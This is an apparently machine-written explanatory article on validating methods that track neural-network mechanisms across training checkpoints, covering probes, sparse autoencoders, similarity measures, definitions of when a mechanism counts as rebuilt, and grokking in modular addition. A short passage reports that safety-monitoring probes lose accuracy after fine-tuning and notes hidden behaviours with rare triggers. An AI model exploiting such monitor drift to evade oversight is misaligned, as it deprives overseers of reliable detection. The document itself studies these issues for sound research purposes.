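# Testing methods that track neural network mechanisms across training against known answers

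## The problem of checking a tracking method when the true mechanism is unknown

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A network's weights are the many numbers that training adjusts slightly at each of thousands of steps. Developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to study how a mechanism (the internal computation behind some behaviour) forms during training, and whether it later changes or is replaced by a different one. They have several methods for doing this, but the methods are hard to check because nobody knows the true history of the mechanisms in an ordinary network, so there is nothing to compare the results with. The obvious solution is to test the methods on networks whose history is known.

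Suppose a language model gets 95% of addition problems right at both step 50,000 and step 60,000 of training. A researcher has a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a problem involves carrying a digit. The probe is right 90% of the time at the earlier checkpoint and 65% of the time at the later one. Training may have replaced the old addition procedure with one that never works out the carry. The procedure may also be unchanged, with the network now representing the carry in a way the old probe doesn't fit. Or the probe may never have detected carrying, and instead relied on something that happened to correlate with it at one checkpoint but not the other. The researcher would be right to report a new mechanism only in the first case, and the model's answers can't show which case is true because they are equally accurate at both checkpoints.

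### What there is to measure inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, typically hundreds or thousands long. The numbers that the network computes while processing an input are called activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

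The list that belongs to a token is its residual stream, and the network works on it layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list separately. These components don't overwrite the list. They add to it, so the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is a running sum,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

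where $h_0$ is the token's starting list, $a_k$ the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of the MLP. Later layers read from this sum and write their own results into it.

Individual positions in the list have no special meaning. If we multiply everything the components write by a rotation matrix $R$ and adjust their reading weights to undo $R$, the network's outputs don't change (ignoring the normalisation steps between layers). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the hidden layer of an MLP, where individual positions do matter because a nonlinear function acts on each number separately.

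The rotation can break a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h$. After the rotation the stream holds $Rh$, so the old probe computes $w \cdot Rh$, which may have nothing to do with carrying. A probe with weights $Rw$ would recover the original reading, because $(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w \cdot h$. Real training never applies such an exact rotation, but it does shift directions in the stream. Barez and colleagues point out that different checkpoints may represent the same thing in different bases, so that a probe fitted at one checkpoint gets worse at another.

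### Real cases of the same drop

Published experiments have produced close analogues of all three readings of the addition example. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes two of them. In one experiment, an added training objective pulled a model's activations towards reconstructions of themselves. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, didn't change. But neither the existing probes nor freshly trained ones could extract certain facts about the input from the activations, so the information was gone from that place in the network. In another experiment, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but the information was still there, since an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift) between old and new activations restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone made up for about half of the drift, and the rest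 also required stretching the space.

The badly fitted probe appears in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which compares probes for truth on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, under 15 different system prompts. The weights were identical throughout, so no mechanism can have changed. For one prompt, a probe carried over from a reference prompt and a freshly fitted probe both scored 1.000 in validation. On a different kind of trial, the carried-over probe scored 0.986 and the fresh one 0.080. Refitting would have corrected for a rotation, but here it made the result far worse. Refitting did help in another of the study's tests, where a carried-over probe fell to 0.282 while refitted ones reached 1.000.

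The causes are often mixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They probed for the pairings of items and names that the model had to remember from its prompt. The score of a probe fitted once at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, but Ravulapalli and Chadha say explicitly that the comparison doesn't support attributing that half to rotation and the other half to lost information. The model's answers also got worse during this run, so it isn't a clean example of performance staying steady while the model's internals change.

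### Three families of methods

To train a probe, the researcher picks a variable, collects activations from one layer and token position over many inputs, and labels each input with the variable's value. The probe is a classifier trained on these pairs. It is usually linear, which makes it in effect one direction in activation space. Many studies report its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a frozen probe loses accuracy, the researcher concludes that the representation has moved relative to the probe. If a refitted probe also loses accuracy, the variable has probably become harder to extract.

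Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied probes that monitor for unsafe behaviour. Fine-tuning the network degraded the frozen probes and retraining the probes restored them, from which the study concludes that the signal survives but its direction shifts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a nearly complete recovery, with a median of 0.981 of the lost AUROC regained over 42 comparisons. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) uses a stricter kind of frozen probe, whose directions are drawn without regard to the variable being tracked and never adjusted, so any change in its readings must come from the network. The study found that these readings and the accuracy of trained probes can develop differently over the same period of training.

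Researchers also draw conclusions when a probe's score stays flat. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a model's first-try accuracy rose from 0.580 to 0.613 during reinforcement learning, while the score of a probe for one kind of arithmetic error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 over 13 checkpoints. The paper concludes that the model's internal representation of errors did not change. In a sensible control, the same pipeline distinguished early checkpoints from late ones at the output token with an AUROC of 0.93. This shows that the pipeline can detect some changes, but not that the probe's score would have changed if the model had switched to another procedure that left errors just as easy to decode. The underlying problem, described by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that probes find correlations, and activations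 can carry a variable that the network never uses.

Feature dictionaries need no variable chosen in advance. Their design follows from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If every feature had its own exactly perpendicular direction, a network with $d$ dimensions could represent at most $d$ features. Nearly perpendicular features interfere with one another, but this does little harm as long as few are active at once. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5, and a cut-off at zero removes them. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

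The usual dictionary is a sparse autoencoder trained on a large number of unlabelled activations. An encoder turns each activation into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. This gives researchers the directions and a record of which inputs activate each one. To follow training, they fit a dictionary at every checkpoint and match up the features, or fit a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, to several checkpoints jointly. They take a new feature as a sign that the network has acquired something.

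Barez and colleagues warn that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot tell such a feature from a new one. Dictionaries also leave a lot out, and a change of mechanism could occur in the part they fail to reconstruct. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary with 16 million features for GPT-4. When researchers ran the model on the dictionary's reconstructions, it performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

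Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It predicts single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can arise without superposition, and that dictionaries can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The hypothesis still matters for choosing test models, because a toy network with more dimensions than features can keep all its features perpendicular. Recovering those features doesn't test whether a dictionary can handle the interference it was designed for.

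**Similarity measures** compare two checkpoints and return a single number. They usually compare activations on the same set of texts, though some compare weights or outputs. Familiar examples are centred kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). CKA depends only on which inputs have similar activations. Rotating the activations does not change this, so CKA avoids the problem that rotation causes for frozen probes. A researcher who plots the number over a training run would interpret a sharp dip as a transition and a plateau as stability.

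The number doesn't identify which feature or component changed at the dip. The plateau doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms stayed the same either, at least for one measure based on weights. This measure checks whether the network's error rises along a straight line between the weights of two checkpoints. Barez and colleagues read such a rise, called a barrier, as a sign that the mechanisms differ, but add that the absence of a barrier doesn't show that they are the same.

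The families can also disagree about a single pair of models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measures the angle by which further training rotates the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and separately tests whether the old probe still works. The direction rotates but the probe still works, so a researcher who measured only the angle would report a change, and one who tested only the probe would not.

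### What a known answer has to contain

Few people in the field dispute the need for tests on networks whose workings are known. Sharkey and colleagues regret that interpretability researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions, and they list testing against ground truth as one remedy. If a person wrote a toy network's weights by hand, anyone can check whether an explanation of it is right. A year later, Barez and colleagues still name toy models with known mechanisms as a direction for future benchmarks.

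Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, and Sharkey and colleagues had already asked for methods that describe how mechanisms change while a network learns. A test of a tracking method needs a more complete set of known answers than the field usually produces, because the final circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour, could have developed in many different ways. Barez and colleagues cite two changes that even a perfect analysis of the last checkpoint would miss. In one, the components that carry out an algorithm changed while the algorithm persisted. In the other, attention heads that had continued repeated patterns began to perform a different function.

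Ground truth for a mechanism's training history has to state what changed, when it changed, and what stayed the same. Without the dates, testers can't tell that a method reported the right event 10,000 steps late. They also need to know what stayed the same to measure the false-alarm rate. Otherwise, they couldn't penalize a method that catches every real transition by reporting one at every checkpoint.

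*Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between language models before and after post-training, the tuning that follows the initial training on text. The probes still worked in part at the position where the model forms its answer, and the paper concludes that post-training reorganised this stage rather than replacing it. That may well be right, but the probes would also work in part if a new mechanism reused some of the old directions. These are ordinary models, with no record of what stayed the same that could show which explanation is correct.

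Researchers can get such a record in three ways, which differ a good deal in strength.

Analysis after the fact is the weakest source of known answers. Researchers train a small network on a simple task and study it until its workings seem clear, but their explanation may later prove incomplete. This happened with networks trained on group operations (tasks such as composing two permutations). In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks' algorithm with representation theory. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, based on cosets. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers them. Anyone who had used the 2023 account as an answer key might have marked a correct tracking method wrong. The dates when mechanisms emerged are even less certain, because analysts have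 to get them from measurements taken during training, and those measurements are themselves tracking methods.

Networks built to follow a known program give firmer answers to check against. A programmer can compile the program into a transformer's weights or train a network under constraints that force it to follow the program, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend both as a basis for benchmarks. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of networks have an objective ground truth at all, but this concern mostly disappears for a compiled network, at least at the program's level of detail. However, a compiled network has no training history. It provides only one known state, and testing a tracking method requires at least two, with a known time of change between them.

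When experimenters plant a change, they decide in advance what it will be and at which step it will happen, and they run a matching series without it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this logic to behaviour, though not to mechanisms. It fine-tunes a model on training sets of fixed size with varying shares of harmful content. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned with no harmful content, because any fine-tuning can alter a model and a comparison with the original would count that as drift. A test of tracking methods needs the same sort of null control, with checkpoints from a run in which training continued but the mechanism didn't change.

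Experimenters who plant a mechanism usually do so through the data and the objective, and gradient descent may satisfy both in a way they didn't intend. They still have to intervene on the activations to check that the network adopted the intended change. This check is easiest when the network started with a constructed mechanism. No published testbed appears to replace one known mechanism with another midway through training and then score probes, dictionaries and similarity measures on the same run. The available evidence comes from tests that each cover part of this procedure.

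## When a mechanism counts as rebuilt

Experimenters have to decide what counts as a new mechanism before they can record what changed during a training run. Almost every training step changes almost every weight, so if they defined a mechanism by its weights, they would count a new one at every checkpoint. Defining it by its outputs would mean never counting a new one while the outputs stayed the same. Researchers have proposed several definitions between these extremes, but these classify even simple cases differently.

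*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a task in which a network receives $n$ numbers, each between 1 and $n$, and must determine whether they are a permutation of 1 to $n$, meaning that each number appears exactly once. With $n = 3$, the answer is yes for 3, 1, 2 and no for 1, 2, 2. A network can solve this by sorting the numbers and comparing the result with 1, 2, 3. It can also solve it without sorting, by counting how often each number occurs, because three numbers from 1 to 3 with no repeats must include all of them.

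### Five kinds of change

Suppose that a network solves this task by sorting at one checkpoint. Five different things could have happened to it by the next.

| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reparametrisation | The weights, and usually the activations | The output on every possible input; a fixed linear map still recovers the old intermediate values | The sorted list now lies along rotated directions, and later weights undo the rotation |
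| Component turnover | The heads or neurons that carry out a step | The steps of the algorithm | A different attention head now does the sorting |
| Algorithm replacement, same outputs | The steps | The answers | The network counts repeats and no longer sorts |
| Algorithm replacement, different outputs | The steps and some of the answers | The task | The network adds up the numbers and checks that the total is 6 |
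| Wrapper | The answers, through a small added transformation | The mechanism underneath | The network still sorts and compares, but a late layer reverses the answer whenever the first number is 3 |

A tracking method should report a new algorithm only in the two cases of replacement. For component turnover, it should ideally name the new components. For a wrapper, it should locate the change after the comparison.

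Some of these categories overlap. If two heads in the same layer exchange all their weights, the function stays the same, so the exchange is both a turnover and a reparametrisation. In real training, one head's contribution is more likely to shrink while another's grows, and the outputs may shift slightly as this happens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues found stable algorithms with fluctuating components in Pythia, a family of open language models.

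Whether a replacement changes the outputs can depend on the test set. There are 27 possible lists of three numbers from 1 to 3, and the adding method gives the right answer for 26 of them. It fails only on 2, 2, 2, which also adds up to 6. Testers who left out that list would see no change in the outputs.

A tester can't distinguish a wrapper from a replacement mechanism by the network's outputs alone, but can with an interchange intervention. This means running the network on one input while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another input. With the wrapper in the table, the list 3, 1, 2 passes the comparison, and the late layer turns the resulting yes into a no. If the tester overwrites the sorted list with the one from 1, 2, 2, the comparison fails and the final answer becomes yes. The sorted list therefore still determines the answer, and only the last step is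 new.

### A reparametrisation in symbols

The simplest example of a reparametrisation is a network with two layers of weights and nothing between them:

$$y = W_2 W_1 x, \qquad h = W_1 x,$$

where $x$ is the input, $h$ the hidden activations and $y$ the output. Take any invertible matrix $R$, and replace $W_1$ by $RW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2R^{-1}$. The output becomes

$$(W_2 R^{-1})(R W_1)\,x = W_2 (R^{-1} R) W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

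which is what it was before, but the hidden activations are now $Rh$.

For instance, suppose the network adds two numbers, with $W_1$ the identity matrix and $W_2 = (1\;\;1)$, and $R$ is a quarter turn. The input (3, 1) gave the hidden activations (3, 1) before the turn and gives (−1, 3) after it. The second layer's weights become (−1, 1), so the output is still 4. The turn changes every hidden activation vector except zero, and a probe that reads the first hidden number now returns −1 instead of 3.

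The hidden layer of an MLP generally doesn't allow such rotations, but if it uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, other changes can still leave the MLP's output the same. These include reordering the neurons, and multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A neuron can also split into two copies, each with outgoing weights half as large.

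### Function and representation come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the pairs $W_1, W_2$ that solve a given task with the smallest possible error. They compared hidden layers using the table of similarities between inputs, $H^\top H$, where each column of $H$ holds the hidden activations for one input. If $R$ is a rotation, $R^\top R$ is the identity and the table doesn't change. If $R$ stretches some directions more than others, the table changes, although the function stays the same.

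A network's hidden activations can vary greatly without changing its outputs. Braun and colleagues found a solution to a small task in which the hidden activations for the items form the shape of an elephant and the outputs are still correct. When they moved a network at random among equally good solutions, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working. A tracking method that treated either result as evidence of a new function would be wrong.

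Conversely, if $W_1$ stays fixed and $W_2$ changes, the network computes a different function even though its hidden activations stay the same. Researchers often test how well one network's activations predict another's, and take a good prediction as a sign that the two process information alike. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, the prediction score depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

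Braun and colleagues then looked for a pressure that would remove this freedom. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't, because the damage from such noise depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $R$ leaves alone. A low error on new data doesn't either. Robustness to noise in the weights does, and a network with one weight per layer shows why. Let $y = w_2 w_1 x$, with input 1 and correct output 1. The weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ give the right answer, and so do $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Now add a small random error to each weight. The first weight multiplies the error in the second, and the second multiplies the error in the first, so the damage grows with $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. That sum is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. With many weights and $P$ training examples, and with the noise suitably scaled, the expected loss is

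$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $c$ is a constant. Among the solutions with the smallest error, those that minimise this sum all have the same table of similarities, fixed by the training data. They differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer.

If training favoured such solutions, tracking would be easier, since CKA ignores rotations and a refitted probe can follow them. Braun and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training may do this, but nobody should assume it without a reason. They showed that nonlinear networks are flexible too by reshaping the hidden activations of a ReLU digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training images.

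### Three definitions of sameness

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, treat two networks as equivalent if their functions $f$ and $g$ satisfy $f(x) = \lambda g(x)$ for every input $x$ and a single positive constant $\lambda$. They hold that the location of a computation shouldn't matter, so a measure of sameness has to ignore any change of weights that preserves the function. They also hold that the result shouldn't depend on a choice of test inputs, because the measure would then miss a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger. They built a measure that meets both requirements, but only for networks with a modified architecture.

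This definition handles reparametrisation perfectly. But if a sorting network and a counting network give the same scores on every list, the definition makes them the same, so it can never detect a replacement that leaves the outputs alone. It can also separate networks that always choose the same answer. *The Clock and the Pizza*, a study of small transformers, provides an example from modular addition, which means adding $a$ and $b$ and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms, both of which place numbers around a circle. The Clock multiplies its inputs to obtain the angle of the sum. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and uses the direction of that point. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, the Pizza's score for a possible answer $c$ at one frequency $k$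 is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

and the Clock's score lacks the first factor. That factor doesn't depend on $c$, so both algorithms rank the possible answers in the same order unless it is zero. It does depend on $a$ and $b$, so no single $\lambda$ converts one function into the other.

A second definition identifies the mechanism with the circuit. On this view, components do the computing, so a different set of components and connections is a different mechanism. Sorting and counting networks will usually differ by this test. But so will two sorting networks that use different heads, so any change of components would count as a new mechanism. The test could also miss a new mechanism, because a network could start counting with the heads it had used for sorting, and a list of its heads would look the same.

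Sun and Toneva define sameness by comparing the sets of networks that implement each program. They use sets because one program can have many implementations and one network can fit several programs, so it is unclear what comparing a single network with a single program establishes. A network implements a program if an allowed map from its activations to the program's variables gives the right values, and if changing the activations has the same effect as changing the variables. Two programs are equivalent if every implementation of one also implements the other.

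A network that implements the sorting program must store the sorted list, and its answer must change accordingly when someone overwrites that list. A counting network doesn't need this list, so it generally fails the test. The definition therefore separates sorting from counting and groups sorting networks together whichever heads they use, as a tracking test must. Sun and Toneva have tried an approximate version of the definition on networks built to sort or count.

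Sun and Toneva prove that unless someone chooses the program's variables beforehand, their definition treats any two networks that compute the same function as the same. For example, a network that sorts and a network that counts, if they give the same outputs, both implement the one-step program "take the list and give the answer", so they are the same at that level.

### Several explanations can fit one network

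Even with a fixed set of possible variables, the evidence may support more than one program. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, *a* and *b*, is true. One way to compute it is "*a* or *b*, but not both". Another is "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The network was small enough for the researchers to list all its possible circuits.

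They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to search for neurons that behaved exactly like the algorithms' intermediate gates. This produced 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

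Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons made the problem worse, raising the median number of circuit readings per network from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, but the benefit levelled off at about four gates.

This is a serious problem for tracking because a researcher could find "*a* or *b*, but not both" at one checkpoint and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*" at the next, even if the weights were identical. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to predict and control the network's behaviour. That may be enough for someone who wants to use a finished model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the mechanism changed, because finding one explanation and then another equally useful one would look like a transition even in an unchanged network.

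Bayat Makou and colleagues found a version of this ambiguity in language models, which have many more possible inputs than networks this small. They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a task that required copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the words were and ran an automated circuit finder three times per condition, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either one, and two circuits from different bands shared 36.6%.

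These differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Connections found in only one condition helped almost as much in the others. Interchange interventions also indicated that the internal representations were interchangeable between bands.

The study has a good positive control. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, then disabled components to confirm that the two rules used different parts of the network. The procedure used on the Pythia models detected differences in both structure and function in these transformers, so it can detect separate mechanisms. In the Pythia models, it could have missed accuracy differences of a percentage point or two, and the researchers didn't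 test for specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

Comparing circuits from two checkpoints therefore requires a baseline from repeated runs at one checkpoint. Here, an overlap of 38.5% appeared even though the weights hadn't changed. Between two checkpoints, the same overlap might be mistaken for a thorough rebuilding.

### When one internal recording is enough

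Recording a network's interior units can distinguish mechanisms that input-output trials can't. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks of four noisy units each, one in which the units feed back into one another and one in which the signal travels along a chain. At a chosen delay between input and output, both networks produce each output with exactly the same probability for each input, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

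Méloux et al. asked whether the accepted criteria pick out one explanation from all those that could fit, and they don't. He et al. had an easier question, because they had two fully specified networks and needed a measurement that would differ between them. Testbed builders can set themselves the easier question, because they choose the mechanisms that the tracking method has to distinguish.

### Fixing the level of description in advance

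To use this advantage, the builders have to write down the candidate programs and their variables before the test starts. They also have to say which maps from activations to variables they will accept, and how closely the network must match the program under interventions. The choice of maps matters because an arbitrarily complicated map could do the sorting itself. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps let almost any network count as an implementation of almost any program.

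Once these choices are made, whether the algorithm changed has a definite answer, but that answer depends on the chosen level. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for the permutation task, four based on sorting and two on counting. One sorts the list and checks that neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, while another sorts it and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. A network that switched from the first to the second would have a new algorithm if the answer key listed all six programs, but the same algorithm if it listed only sorting and counting.

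Even the distinction between sorting and counting is not clear-cut. One of the counting programs replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks for repeats. When the numbers are all different, each count is the number's position in sorted order, starting from zero.

In *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue that no precise rule can capture the ordinary idea of "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, and another subtracts repeatedly. Starting from 17 and 5, division gives 2 in one step, while subtraction passes through 12 and 7 first. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. On a machine that writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is to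 subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. A 2025 paper with the same main title proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no rule.

A testbed doesn't need a universal rule for when a mechanism counts as rebuilt, but it does need a correct description of its networks, whatever level of detail it chooses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds one abstract algorithm in both Clock and Pizza networks, which can still be called different at a finer level. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock, as originally described, doesn't arise in practice. They examined networks released with the original study and grouped neurons by frequency. In the supposed Clock network, a group's inputs formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network,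 with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. If they are right, an answer key that recorded a change from Pizza to Clock in such networks would be wrong at any level.

A network may also contain both algorithms for part of its training. Sun and Toneva describe a network that runs two circuits in parallel and averages their outputs. If one circuit sorts and the other counts, overwriting the sorted list moves the output only halfway toward the answer for the new list. The builders have to decide in advance how to label a checkpoint that contains both algorithms, and the obvious way is to set a threshold for how strongly each intermediate value must control the answer.

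Thresholds can make gradual changes look sudden. He and colleagues measured circuit size as the smallest number of hidden units that could carry an answer from one input to another more than 90% of the time. In one recurrent network, this number fell from four to three between two checkpoints because the best set of three units had just passed 90%. Accuracy was 100% at both checkpoints. If an answer key gives the underlying score at every checkpoint as well as when it crossed the threshold, testers can tell whether a method missed a real transition or only used a different threshold.

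## Small training tasks whose transitions have been worked out

In a few small tasks, ordinary training takes a network from one solution to another, and researchers know a good deal about both. Researchers did not build these transitions in, so they had to work out afterwards when each one happened. Their methods differed across the four tasks described here, and some of the estimated times are much more reliable than others.

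### Modular addition

Networks trained on modular addition show a behaviour called grokking: they get every training example right early on, but start to get unseen examples right only much later. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data, here one training step each).

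The finished network adds numbers by treating them as angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through $k$ full circles, so numbers with the same remainder have the same angle. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding, which gives each number its starting list of activations, supplies the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
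2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. The output weights add up these values over several frequencies, and the network chooses the $c$ with the highest total.

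With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At $k = 14$, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at $k = 35$, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability) rose considerably when Nanda and colleagues deleted any of these from the output scores, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything else.

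They then applied similar deletions to checkpoints from the whole run. The output scores $z$ at any checkpoint are a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, which can be split into three parts,

$$z = z_{\text{const}} + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}},$$

where $z_{\text{key}}$ holds the waves that the finished network uses. Restricted loss is the loss of $z_{\text{const}} + z_{\text{key}}$, and it falls as the Fourier algorithm becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss of $z_{\text{const}} + z_{\text{rest}}$ on the training pairs. Memorised answers are spread over many waves, so deleting a few hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as it comes to rely on the algorithm.

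Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the run into three phases. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, test loss suddenly dropped as weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, removed the rest of the memorised solution. Dating the new algorithm by test performance would therefore have placed it about 8,000 epochs after it began to form.

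These boundaries are bends in smooth curves, so they don't date the transition to the nearest step. In four more runs with different random starting weights, memorisation was again complete by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The networks also settled on different sets of three or four frequencies, so a tester would need a separate answer key for each run.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process differently, into one stage of memorisation followed by two of generalisation. He, Wang and colleagues trained a two-layer network without attention to add modulo 23, using 75% of the pairs. In the first generalisation stage, training still reduces the loss by enlarging the weights, while weight decay prunes each neuron to a single frequency, and the test loss falls sharply. In the second, which starts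 at about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

The two accounts differ on how the weights changed as well as on the number of stages. In Nanda and colleagues' run, the weights were already shrinking during circuit formation, before the test loss fell. In He and colleagues' run, the weights were still growing while the test loss fell. The runs used different networks, moduli and weight decay strengths, any of which might explain the difference. A tester therefore can't assume that the timeline from one network applies to another trained on the same task.

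He and colleagues also describe the memorised solution, which is the less well understood of the two. Their network first learned the training pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. Its accuracy on the remaining training pairs fell to zero, and it learned those afterwards. During this stage, every neuron already contained many frequencies, which grew at different rates. A tracking method that reported Fourier features at this stage would be correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from them that the network could already generalise.

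### In-context linear regression

Language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a version simple enough that the best answers are known. The transformer sees a series of pairs $(x, y)$ with $y = t \cdot x$ plus noise, and it has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. The vector $t$, called the task, is hidden and stays the same throughout a sequence. All the training sequences use tasks from a fixed set of $M$ vectors, drawn beforehand from a Gaussian distribution.

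The best prediction depends on what one assumes about $t$. If $t$ could be anything drawn from the Gaussian, the best estimate comes from ridge regression,

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far, $Y$ holds their outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $t$ must be one of the $M$ training tasks, the best estimate is an average of those tasks, weighted by how well each one fits the examples:

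$$\hat t_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\, t_m}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_m = \sum_j (y_j - t_m \cdot x_j)^2.$$

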